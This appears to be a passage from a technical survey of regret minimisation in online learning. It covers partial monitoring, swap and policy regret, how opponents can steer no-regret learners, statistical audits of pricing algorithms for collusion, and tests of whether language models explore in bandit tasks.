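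For the spam filter with a price of 0.3 and a million rounds, the bound is about 21,600 for regret against neighbours and 30,800 for swap regret, or 0.03 per round. The bound is of order $N\sqrt{T\log N}$, the same as for the bandit algorithms with Exp3 learners. So in a locally observable game, not seeing its own payoff need not slow the agent by more than a constant factor, although the constant may be large.

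The result extends to random signals, provided the agent knows how likely each signal is for every action and outcome. A user's rating of an answer would be such a signal if the agent knew how often users approve of bad answers. Foster and Rakhlin report that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz had already bounded internal regret at order $T^{2/3}$ for games that aren't locally observable but have a linear relation between signals and losses.

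### When the signals leave the payoff open

If the spam filter can never ask whether a message was spam, no algorithm can guarantee that its regret per round goes to zero. The filter sees the same thing whether all its messages are spam or none are, so any way of guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

Aldo Rustichini proposed a weaker standard in 1999. It compares the agent's average payoff with the most it could have guaranteed if it had known the average signals beforehand. Perchet (2010), in *Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring*, explains the idea using a flag, which lists for each action how often it would produce each signal. Several different outcome frequencies may produce the same flag, and the agent has no way of telling them apart. For a mixed action $x$, meaning a probability distribution over actions, and a flag $f$, the guaranteed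 payoff is

$$W(x,f)=\min_{y\text{ compatible with }f}u(x,y),$$

where $u(x,y)$ is the average utility of $x$ when the outcomes have frequencies $y$.

Suppose the filter can't ask, but learns after each decision whether the message was sent in bulk. Personal messages are never spam, while bulk messages may be spam or newsletters. If 30% of messages are bulk, the share of spam is between 0 and 30%. Keeping everything guarantees a payoff of 0.7, and no other mixed action guarantees more. If 80% are bulk, keeping everything guarantees only 0.2 and filing everything guarantees 0. Tossing a coin for every message guarantees 0.5, which is the best possible.

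The best response may therefore be a mixed action even though each action in it looks bad by itself. This is a problem for swap regret, which groups rounds by the action played. Among the rounds where the coin landed on "file", filing has a guaranteed payoff of 0 and tossing a coin has a guaranteed payoff of 0.5. The agent would seem to regret filing, although tossing the coin was the best it could do.

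Ehud Lehrer and Eilon Solan avoided this by grouping rounds by the mixed action that the agent used. Let $\bar f_x$ be the average flag over the rounds in which the agent used $x$, and $\bar u_x$ its average payoff in them. The regret for $x$ is the share of rounds in which the agent used it, multiplied by

$$\max_z W(z,\bar f_x)-\bar u_x.$$

The agent may use only a finite family of mixed actions. Otherwise it could use a slightly different one in each round, and every share would tend to zero without any learning. Perchet noted in 2010 that the regret depends on which family the agent chooses. *Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring: Calibration-Based Optimal Algorithms* (Perchet, 2011) removed much of this arbitrariness by proving that some finite family, determined by the payoffs and signals, contains a best response to every flag. In the example without questions, the family needs only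 two actions, to keep or to toss a coin.

Perchet's algorithm makes calibrated forecasts of the flag and plays a best response to each one. In each round, the filter would forecast whether bulk messages make up less or more than half, then keep the message if the forecast is "less than half" and toss a coin if it is "more than half". Because the forecasts are calibrated, the average share of bulk messages in the rounds with the forecast "less than half" is below half, apart from an error that vanishes with time. Keeping the message was therefore the best response in those rounds.

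Earlier algorithms, including Lehrer and Solan's, forecast from a fine grid of possible flags. A grid with spacing ε leaves a regret of about ε that never disappears, and the number of grid points grows like $(1/ε)^{SN}$, where S is the number of signals. With three actions, two signals and ε = 0.1, that is about a million points. Perchet instead divides the flags into finitely many regions, each with its own best response, which avoids this lasting regret.

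How fast the regret falls depends on whether the agent has to explore. In the bulk-mail example it sees the same signal whatever it does, and its average regret after $n$ rounds is of order $n^{-1/2}$. If the signal depends on the action, the agent must sometimes play at random to estimate the whole flag. Perchet's algorithm does so with a probability proportional to $n^{-1/3}$. Importance weighting then gives an error of order

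$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\cdot n^{-1/3}}}=n^{-1/3},$$

which matches the cost of the random play. This is the same balance as in the asking game, and total regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$.

The rate is the best possible in general. If asking a question incurs the same loss as a wrong guess, every algorithm has an average regret above $n^{-1/3}/7$ on some sequence of messages, or 0.0014 after a million rounds. The upper bound has a much larger constant, which depends on the number of regions, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of actions and signals. *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring* (2011) takes a different approach that leads to algorithms whose computation per round stays constant over time.

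Lehrer and Solan's guarantee is much weaker than low swap regret. Suppose 80% of messages are bulk and all of those are spam. Filing everything would be right 80% of the time, but the agent keeps tossing its coin and is right half the time. Its ordinary swap regret is about 0.3 per round, or 300,000 over a million rounds, while its regret by Lehrer and Solan's measure tends to zero. The agent has done as well as its signals allowed it to guarantee, and it may never learn that it could have done better.

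Less informative signals can also make the standard easier to meet, because they lower the payoff that any alternative could have guaranteed. A filter that receives no information meets it by tossing a coin for every message. A good score therefore means little without a description of the signals. If the signals determine the expected payoff of every action, $W$ is that payoff, some single action is always a best response, and the comparison is again with what the alternatives would have earned.

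Having no regret by Lehrer and Solan's measure also no longer guarantees a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a sender profits whenever spam gets through, and so sends only spam, while a filter without signals decides by coin toss whether to file each message as spam. The sender has no regret, and the filter has none by this measure. But their record of play isn't a correlated equilibrium, because the filter would double its payoff by filing every message as spam.

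## What does the guarantee mean when other agents learn and respond?

When several bandit learners play one another, each is part of the others' environment. If every player's swap regret on the actions actually played is at most ε per round, their record of play is an ε-correlated equilibrium of the stage game, the one-round game they keep repeating.

The players' behaviour itself may never settle. Hartline illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie scores −6 for both players. If the players take turns switching to their best response, they cycle forever through the six combinations that aren't ties. In the rounds where a player chose Paper, the opponent chose Rock and Scissors equally often, so Paper broke even. Switching to Rock or Scissors in those rounds would have led to some ties and lost on average. The same is true of the other two choices, so neither player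 has any swap regret.

### Exploration that never fades

Suppose two machines must pick the same one of two radio channels, A or B. Each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. They have settled on A, but each still picks a channel uniformly at random in 10% of rounds, so each plays B 5% of the time. The combinations then have these frequencies:

| | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
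| First plays A | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| First plays B | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |

In the rounds where the first machine played B, it matched the other only 5% of the time, whereas A would have matched 95% of the time. Replacing B with A would therefore have gained an average of 0.9 in those rounds, or 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 per round overall. This gap does not shrink with more rounds, so the record of play never becomes better than a 0.045-correlated equilibrium.

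The machines lose more than this gap. Each earns 0.905 per round instead of 1, a loss of 0.095. The other machine's random play causes 0.05 of that loss, and no replacement rule could recover that part.

The gap closes only if the share of rounds spent exploring shrinks toward zero. In Hartline's simple bandit algorithm, that share is $\sqrt[3]{N\ln N/T}$ for $N$ actions and $T$ rounds. With two actions and a million rounds, it is about 1.1%, which would reduce the gap to about 0.0055.

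Permanent exploration can also change what the players learn to do. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.96, and a risky one pays 1 if both players choose it and 0 otherwise. If both always choose the risky action, neither gains by switching. But if each picks between the two at random in 10% of rounds, the risky action pays only 0.95 on average, and each player does better by switching to the safe one.

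### How an opponent can steer a learner

A learner with low external regret can still be manipulated. Many standard algorithms rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of another. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls such algorithms mean-based and shows that commonly used versions of Exp3 are among them. An opponent who knows that the learner is mean-based can predict its actions and build up misleading payoff totals.

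Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, give an example with a leader who picks a row and a learner who picks a column. With one small payoff set to 0.1, the game is as follows, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, and the learner always picks the column with the highest total so far. In the first half, the learner plays Left and builds up a total of 50. Once the leader switches, Left loses 1 per round, so its lead is gone after 50 rounds. The learner then moves to Right, because Middle still has a total of −450. Middle catches up only in the last round, and until then the leader earns 2 per round, for a total of 900.

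The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the leader could earn per round if it announced a fixed mixture of rows and the learner played its best response. Here that value is 0, because if the leader plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner picks Middle and the leader loses 2, and otherwise no column gives the leader more than 0 on average.

The learner also ends with a total of 0, and no single column would have given it a higher total, so its external regret is 0. But the leader played Bottom in all 450 rounds where the learner played Right. Middle would have given the learner 1 in each of those rounds, so its swap regret is 450.

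A learner with low swap regret would not have stayed on Right. In Blum and Mansour's construction, the copy responsible for Right learns mainly from rounds in which the learner plays Right, so the old losses on Middle count for little. Deng and colleagues proved that against any no-swap-regret learner, no leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round plus a vanishing amount. This is because, if we group the rounds by the learner's action, the leader's moves within each group amount to a mixture of rows, and the learner's action is nearly a best response to that mixture. The leader therefore averages at most about the Stackelberg value in every group.

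However, the leader keeps its first-mover advantage. Deng and colleagues show that, under a mild condition on the game, the leader can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner.

The protection also depends on how small the swap regret is compared with the stakes. Hartline bounds the leader's extra gain by the learner's swap regret times a constant that can be very large. Suppose the leader earns 1 in a round only if the learner picks an action that is 0.01 worse for the learner than its best one. A swap regret of 0.01 per round then lets the leader earn 1 in every round, even though the Stackelberg value is 0. For a learner with a hundred actions, Ito's bound guarantees swap regret that low only after about 100 million rounds, ignoring constants.

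Low external regret is enough in two cases. With only two actions, the gain from exchanging them equals the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second, so swap regret is at most twice the external regret. In zero-sum games, whatever the leader gains the learner loses, so the learner's external regret limits the leader's total gain. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, show that this gain can still grow on the order of √T over T rounds, even when the learner acts on noisy payoff totals, under certain conditions on the noise and the game. Over a million rounds, that averages about 0.001 per round.

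Finding the best way to steer a learner is hard in general. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan that falls short of the best one by less than a certain fixed amount per round, even if it knows the learner's rule exactly. This result concerns the hardest games, so it offers a learner little protection when a simple plan works, as in the example above, where the plan is just one switch halfway through.

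### When the learner has private information

Braverman and colleagues study a seller who offers one item per round. The buyer values it at 1/4 in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. The buyer runs a separate mean-based learner for each value, and each learner chooses whether to bid. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most T/4 over T rounds.

Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for the first half and charges 1 in the second half. When the value is 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per round at first and then loses 1/2 per round, so its total from bidding stays positive until the end and it keeps buying. When the value is 1/4, the buyer stops buying two-thirds of the way through. The seller earns T/3. With more possible bids and careful timing, the seller can extract almost the buyer's entire value, or T/2. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg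 and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to several buyers.

Low swap regret for each value separately doesn't prevent this. The learner for value 1/2 earned nothing, but it would also have earned nothing by never bidding, so its swap regret is 0. It would have gained about 1/6 per round by copying the learner for value 1/4, which stopped sooner. Braverman and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that also has low regret against acting as if the value were lower, and proved that a seller facing it can earn at most a vanishing amount per round more than the best fixed price would. The Stackelberg limit for ordinary swap regret applies when payoffs are common knowledge, but games with private information need a stronger condition.

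### Games with changing states

So far, the players have repeated the same game in every round. In a Markov game, their actions also determine the next state, and with it the payoffs available later. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extends bandit learning to this setting. Each episode has H steps, and there are S possible states.

For every combination of state and step, each agent keeps a separate bandit algorithm and an estimate, $V$, of the total reward it can still collect from there. After acting, the agent sees its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It updates the bandit algorithm using $r+V(s')$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the payoff of its action. It also moves its estimate for the current state towards $r+V(s')$ plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for states the agent has rarely visited, which raises the payoff of actions that lead there.

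The bandit algorithms must work even when an adversary chooses the payoffs, because each agent's payoffs keep changing as the others learn and as it revises its own estimates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agents reach an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium in $H^5SN/ε^2$ episodes if their algorithms have low external regret, and an ε-correlated equilibrium in $H^5SN^2/ε^2$ episodes if they have low swap regret.

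The extra factor of N arises because the bandit swap-regret bound, of order $N\sqrt T$, is √N times the external-regret bound, and the number of episodes grows with the square of the regret bound. Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound of $H^3SN/ε^2$ for both kinds of equilibrium, so the extra factor may not be necessary.

For ten agents with ten actions each, five steps, ten states and ε = 0.5, these formulas give about 1.25 million and 12.5 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier centralised method, whose episode count grows with the number of joint actions, needs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. With V-learning, the number of agents affects the episode count only through a logarithm.

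The guarantee is narrower than in a repeated game because it requires every agent to run V-learning. It concerns a policy that the agents assemble after training, in which they use a shared random seed to pick among their earlier policies.

### Seeing the total of the others' actions

In some markets, an agent observes more than its own payoff. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) considers agents whose immediate rewards depend on their own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as total electricity demand. Each agent knows its own reward function and either observes the aggregate or works it out from the price. It can therefore calculate the reward each of its actions would have earned in that step, as it could with full information.

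The agent still can't tell which state another action would have led to, so it has only bandit feedback on future payoffs. It adds each action's calculated immediate loss to that action's total and estimates the future part with Exp3-IX, which updates only the action played. To reach a correlated equilibrium, the agent runs one such learner per action and updates one of them at a time, as in Ito's algorithm.

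This extra information doesn't improve the worst-case rate, which is again about $H^5SN^2/ε^2$ episodes for correlated equilibrium. Immediate rewards are only a small part of what the agent has to learn. With five steps left, for example, they make up at most a fifth of the range of possible losses.

Mu and colleagues tested the version for coarse correlated equilibrium on a simulated grid with ten households, each choosing its electricity use in five periods. Total payoff was at most 5. After 20,000 episodes, the most any household could gain by deviating from the current policies was 0.332, compared with 0.372 for a version with only bandit feedback. This improvement of about 11% is modest, and they didn't test the swap-regret version.

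Independent deep Q-learning, another algorithm in the same test, left a much larger incentive to deviate (0.81), but its households earned 14.6 yuan per episode, compared with 12.9. Agents can evidently have more regret and still earn more.

### How others would have reacted

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example of how this can happen. Each of two players cooperates or defects. Both earn 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. Suppose the agent's opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the agent's previous move.

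An agent that always defects earns about 0.2 per round. Its swap regret is 0, because the opponent was defecting too and cooperating against those moves would have earned nothing. But if the agent had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 0.6 per round. Over a million rounds, the difference is about 400,000, which swap regret doesn't measure.

Swap regret misses this loss because it holds the opponent's moves fixed. Policy regret, the alternative mentioned earlier, counts it:

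$$\max_b\sum_t u_t(b,\dots,b)\;-\;\mathbb E\sum_t u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

Here $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ is the agent's payoff in round $t$ if it has played $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The benchmark is what the agent would have earned by playing $b$ from the start, taking into account how its opponent would have responded.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an agent with no policy regret must also have no external regret. It need not, for example when its opponent plays tit-for-tat. An agent that always cooperates then has no policy regret, but its external regret is 0.4 per round, because defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0.6. Every round of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to external regret, so an agent can't keep both kinds of regret low against tit-for-tat.

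No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in general. An environment could give the agent a payoff of 0 forever if its first action was A, and 1 forever if it was anything else. An agent that starts with A half the time then has policy regret of about T/2, whatever it learns later.

A guarantee is possible if the opponent remembers only the agent's last $m$ moves. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* gives a simple method, which is to repeat each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds and pass the average payoff to an ordinary bandit algorithm. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the current action, so it reacts as it would if the agent had always played that way. If the bandit algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

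$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer batches reduce the share of rounds that reflect old behaviour, but give the algorithm fewer observations. If R(J) is of order √J, the best batch length is of order $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Against tit-for-tat, which has a memory of one move, Exp3 with batches of 47 rounds has policy regret of at most about 43,000 over a million rounds, ignoring lower-order terms.

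Switching costs are another case with a memory of one move, because the penalty depends only on whether the current action differs from the last. Batches help because the agent can switch only once per batch. The 2012 paper left open whether $T^{2/3}$ was the best possible rate. The rate given earlier for bandits with switching costs is also of order $T^{2/3}$, so no method can do much better in general.

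The same approach works for a version of swap regret in which the replacement rule applies to the agent's whole history and the opponent reacts to the changed moves. With Huang and Pan's algorithm, the bound is of order $(NT)^{2/3}$ for a fixed memory, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why best response is still a useful test

Whether ignoring other agents' reactions is a flaw depends on what the test is for. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. An algorithm with low swap regret would undercut its rival, whereas one with low policy regret would learn to keep prices high because its rival would follow, and customers would pay more.

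Hartline defines competitive behaviour as best response, with audits of pricing algorithms in mind. A seller might post a high price to get its rivals to raise theirs, or because it doesn't know a better one, and an auditor can't tell which from its prices alone. In either case the seller isn't best responding, so it fails the test.

Swap regret also requires less information than policy regret, because an agent that explores can estimate it by importance weighting. Policy regret depends on how the other agents would have behaved after a history that never happened. To estimate it, an agent has to play the same action for long runs and make an assumption about how much the others remember.

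## Can an outsider verify low swap regret from records of chosen actions?

An agent that explores can estimate its own swap regret, and an outsider with the right records can do the same calculation. Researchers have worked this out in detail for one purpose, checking whether pricing algorithms collude. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed a test that a regulator could run on the data a seller's algorithm collects.

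Under the prevailing reading of US antitrust law, illegal collusion requires an express agreement, and algorithms can arrive at high prices without one. A regulator can learn little about a neural network's behaviour from its source code. Tests on simulated inputs can mislead because the algorithm may behave differently in the real market, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did outside emissions tests. The regulator can avoid both problems by using records from the market itself.

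### Low swap regret as a sign of competition

Sellers who collude keep their prices above what would be most profitable for each of them, given the others' prices. A seller with low swap regret, which the 2024 paper calls calibrated regret, is charging close to its most profitable price, so Hartline and colleagues treat low swap regret as sufficient evidence that it isn't colluding. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, and it can use what it knows about demand. If hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays, their prices move together, but each may still be responding to the market as well as it can.

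Low external regret isn't enough to show low swap regret. In one of their examples, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose both sellers charge 0.66, except that the first can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.50, and charges them 0.30. The first seller earns about 0.178 per round, slightly more than any single price would have earned, so it has no external regret. But charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 would have earned it about 0.013 more per round. Swap regret counts this loss, while in external regret the profit from the low-value buyers offsets it.

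Although high swap regret doesn't prove collusion, Hartline and colleagues argue that regulators could require every seller to pass a test for low swap regret, because algorithms that achieve it are readily available.

### The record and the test

For each round, the record must contain the price the seller posted, the demand it observed, and the probability its algorithm assigned to each price. The regulator also has to know that the seller drew its prices with those probabilities, which Hartline and colleagues say cryptography can ensure. The regulator doesn't need the rivals' prices or the seller's exact cost, only a range of plausible costs.

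Let $x_t(p)$ be the demand at price $p$ in round $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $\pi_t(p)$ be the probability of posting that price. The regulator uses importance weighting to turn the observed demand into an estimate, $\hat x_t(p)$, for every price. For a seller with cost $c$, the estimated gain per round from replacing $p$ with $q$ is

$$\hat g(p,q)=\frac1T\sum_t\pi_t(p)\bigl[(q-c)\,\hat x_t(q)-(p-c)\,\hat x_t(p)\bigr].$$

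To estimate swap regret, the regulator chooses the best $q$ for each $p$ and adds up the gains. The regulator repeats this for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest estimate, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.

The regulator then adds an error margin. Let π be the minimum exploration probability, meaning the lowest probability that the seller gave to any price in any round. With N possible prices, a highest price of $\bar p$ and a permitted error rate of α, the margin is at most

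$$\delta=N\bar p\left(\frac1\pi+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N^2/\alpha)}{T}}.$$

For a target regret of $r$, the seller passes if the estimate plus the margin is at most $2r$. A seller that has explored too little therefore fails, however competitive it is. With enough rounds, a seller whose regret is at most $r$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and one whose regret exceeds $2r$ at every plausible cost fails with at least the same probability. The number of rounds needed is

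$$T=2\ln\frac{2N^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{2N\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac1\pi+1\right)^2.$$

(The theorem in the paper omits the 2 in front of $N\bar p$, but the proof requires it, which makes the number of rounds four times as large.)

### A price posted 1% of the time

Suppose a seller with a known cost of 0.10 can charge 1.00 or 0.60, and charges 1.00 with probability 99%. In every round, 20% of buyers would buy at 1.00 and 80% at 0.60. The seller earns 0.18 at the high price and would earn 0.40 at the low one, so its swap regret is 0.99 × 0.22, or about 0.22 per round.

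In 10,000 rounds, the seller charges 0.60 about 100 times. The estimated demand at 0.60 is 0.8/0.01 = 80 in each of those rounds and 0 in the others, which averages 0.8. But the number of rounds at 0.60 varies by chance. The estimated regret is 0.14 if there are 80 such rounds and 0.30 if there are 120. Both counts are about two standard deviations from the average of 100.

The following table shows how the error margin and the data needed depend on the rarer price, for a target of 0.1 and an error rate of 5%:

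| Probability of the rarer price | Error margin after a million rounds | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.019 | 146,000 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 2 million |
| 1% | 0.64 | 166 million |
| 0.1% | 6.4 | 16 billion |

The test is just as demanding for an honest seller. If this seller charged 0.60 in 99% of rounds and 1.00 in the rest, its regret would be only 0.002. But it would need about 10 million rounds of data to pass, even if its estimated regret were zero.

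A seller whose algorithm explores too little can add random pricing. If it picks uniformly among all N prices in a fraction Nπ of rounds, its regret rises by at most Nπ, which is 0.02 in the example. A lower regret target allows less random pricing. If π shrinks in proportion to $r/N$, the rounds needed grow as $N^4/r^4$, so halving the target requires about 16 times as many rounds.

A seller can explore less over time, but the margin vanishes only if the probability of the rarest price falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$. The uniform play recommended for Exp3 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, which is slightly too fast. A seller that relied on it might have to explore more to pass the audit than to learn good prices.

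These requirements are large partly because the margin is calculated cautiously. The calculation assumes that the error in each round could be as large as about 1/π, so the data needed grow as 1/π². The variance of the error is only about 1/π. Freedman's inequality, a standard inequality that uses the variance, would reduce the 166 million rounds to about 1.6 million.

### Prices the seller never tries

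The 2024 test doesn't work when a seller chooses a price with probability zero, because the margin becomes infinite. Sellers may have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) therefore replaces regret with pessimistic regret, the highest swap regret compatible with the data.

To find it, the regulator assumes the highest possible demand at every untried price. Demand can't rise when the price rises, so demand at an untried price is at most the demand at the next lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the regulator assumes everybody would have bought.

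Take the honest seller from the last example, which usually charges 0.60 and earns 0.40. Suppose there is a third possible price that it never tries:

| Untried price | Highest possible demand | Highest possible profit | Pessimistic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

With a target of 0.1 and enough data, the seller can pass without trying 0.40, which would have earned less even if everybody had bought, or 0.65, which is too close to 0.60 to earn much more. But it can't pass without trying 0.90, because the record doesn't rule out that 80% of buyers would have paid that much. This holds even if only 30% would have, in which case the seller was right to avoid that price.

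The regulator assigns these worst-case values round by round. Suppose the seller gave 0.90 a small positive probability in half the rounds, and 30% of buyers would have paid it. The price would count as earning 0.24 in those rounds and 0.64 in the others. The average, 0.44, is only 0.04 more than the seller earns at 0.60, so the pessimistic regret would fall from 0.24 to about 0.04. But the margin still depends on the lowest positive probability. Never charging 0.65 adds about 0.04 to the seller's regret, while charging it in 0.1% of rounds would raise the margin after a million rounds from about 1 to about 10. A seller may therefore do better in the audit by never trying a price than by trying it very rarely.

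Hartline and colleagues proved that no audit can be much more lenient and still reliably catch sellers with high regret. Two markets that differ only in demand at untried prices produce the same records, so the regulator has to allow for the one in which the seller's regret is higher.

The 2025 paper also covers records that contain prices but no probabilities. If the algorithm changes its probabilities slowly, the regulator can estimate them from how often each price appears over a stretch of rounds. The guaranteed accuracy is poor for rare prices. With two prices and a million rounds, even if no probability changes by more than one millionth per round, the error bound is about 0.04 at 95% confidence, which is four times the probability of the rarer price in the example.

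### Costs the regulator does not know

A seller can also pass by appearing to have higher costs than it does. In the two-price example, the seller that usually charges 1.00 has a regret of about 0.22 at its true cost of 0.10. If its cost were 0.47, both prices would be about equally profitable and its regret would be close to zero. Given enough data, a regulator who considers costs of up to 0.50 plausible would have to pass this seller.

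Hartline and colleagues showed in simulations that this can happen without deception. They used the same market as before, with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 and 19 possible prices. Both sellers ran Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each price, and explored in 1% of rounds. In 100 runs of a million rounds each, the sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

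The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30, so the seller would have escaped detection with a threshold of 0.006. When its rival charges 0.65, the first seller sells to about 34% of buyers at 0.60 and 44% at 0.50. If its cost is 0.10, it earns more at the lower price (0.176 versus 0.169), but if its cost is 0.25, it earns less (0.110 versus 0.119), and 0.60 looks like a competitive price.

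This comparison leaves out the error margin. With 19 prices and 1% exploration, the margin after a million rounds is about 150, so no seller could have passed under the full rule at any assumed cost. The simulations show that uncertainty about costs can make the test unreliable even when the estimate of regret is exact, but they don't show that the complete test works on a realistic amount of data. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their bound requires a lot of data, and suggest the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

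One suggestion for limiting hidden costs is for regulators to investigate which costs are reasonable in a given market. Regulators could also require companies that supply pricing software to log the costs their customers enter.

### One run and many possible runs

The audit measures the regret of the prices and probabilities in one record, not the regret of the algorithm that produced them. Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin at the start to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes the audit. The record would look the same if the seller had never considered colluding, so no audit of the record alone could estimate the average regret over both outcomes of the toss. Hartline and colleagues accept this limit because they think regulation should judge what a seller did in the market.

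A regulator who can query the algorithm can learn more about what it would have done. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) considers pricing policies that no longer learn and always respond to the same recent prices in the same way. The auditor queries each seller's policy for the price it would set after every possible combination of recent prices, and draws an arrow from each combination to the one that would follow. If the sellers punish price cuts before returning to high prices, many paths pass through the same low-price combination.

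In 1,800 pairs of policies trained by Q-learning, three such features of the graph each had an absolute correlation of between 0.57 and 0.67 with a profit-based measure of collusion. The method requires no information about costs or demand, so hidden costs do not affect it. But the auditor needs access to the sellers' policies, and the method can miss collusion in which a single price cut leads to low prices forever.

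Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that California and New York have recently taken a different approach, enacting rules aimed at the exchange of information between pricing algorithms. They prove that, in some games, algorithms with no swap regret inevitably generate information that players can profit from. A ban on all such information would therefore also exclude algorithms that compete.

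### AI assistants

No one appears to have applied a swap-regret audit to an AI assistant. The nearest recent work is *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI agents use logged outcomes. It changes one feature of the log at a time, such as which score belongs to which action, and checks whether the agent's next decision changes. This can show whether an agent relies on the recorded scores or on something irrelevant, such as the order of the records, but it doesn't measure how much better other actions would have done.

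A swap-regret audit of an assistant would need a fixed list of actions, the probability of each one, and a utility for every outcome. It also couldn't use the rule that demand falls as prices rise, which limits the worst case for untried prices. Without some similar rule, an action the assistant never tried might have had a utility of 1 in every round. An assistant with an average utility of 0.7 would then have a pessimistic regret of at least 0.3 per round, however good its choices were.

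## Do language models explore enough when they learn from their own outcomes?

A language model can learn in a bandit problem without any change to its weights. A program prompts the model with a description of the task and the results so far, and the model chooses the next action. The program then adds the outcome to the prompt and repeats the process. What the model learns stays in that prompt and doesn't carry over to other users, as it might with retraining. Training on text doesn't make a model follow Exp3 or any other algorithm with a regret guarantee, so researchers have to test whether it explores.

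### Early results

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a repeated choice between five buttons. One button gave 1 point 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. The paper compared the models with a greedy rule, which tries each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average so far, and with two standard bandit algorithms. Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each button's average, and the bonus is larger for buttons it has tried less often. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each button from the evidence so far and picks the button with the highest value.

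In more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 chose the best button only a few times and then abandoned it. Some other setups failed by choosing all the buttons about equally often until the end. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with a prompt that hinted it should explore, gave it a table of each button's average and number of plays, and told it to reason step by step. With that prompt, it earned about as much as Thompson sampling in 40 runs of 200 rounds, but the same setup failed without the table.

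The wording of the goal also matters. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) found that models of the same generation had lower regret when the prompt told them to find out which action was best, rather than just to pull the best one. With this prompt and two actions, GPT-4 roughly matched the standard algorithms when the gap between the actions was at least 0.4, but it still struggled when the gap was 0.2.

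Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured external regret in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* and got better results, but mostly in an easier setting. Their main tests had two actions and full information. The prompt listed the past losses of both actions, so the model did not need to explore. GPT-4's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in most of these tests, including some in which the losses followed a trend or a cycle. Over 500 rounds of random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as $T^{0.85}$, compared with about $T^{0.6}$ for a standard no-regret algorithm. They tested bandit feedback separately, where a model that does well with full information may still fail.

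Even with full information, GPT-4 failed against an adaptive adversary that assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action the model was more likely to play and 0 to the other. If the model plays one action with probability 0.7 in every round, it loses 7 per round on average. One of the two actions must have an average loss of at most 5 over the run, so the model's regret is at least 2 per round. It can keep its regret low only by keeping its probabilities close to 50%. Park and colleagues found no statistical evidence that GPT-4's regret per round was falling in this test, or in one where the better action alternated and the losses were noisy.

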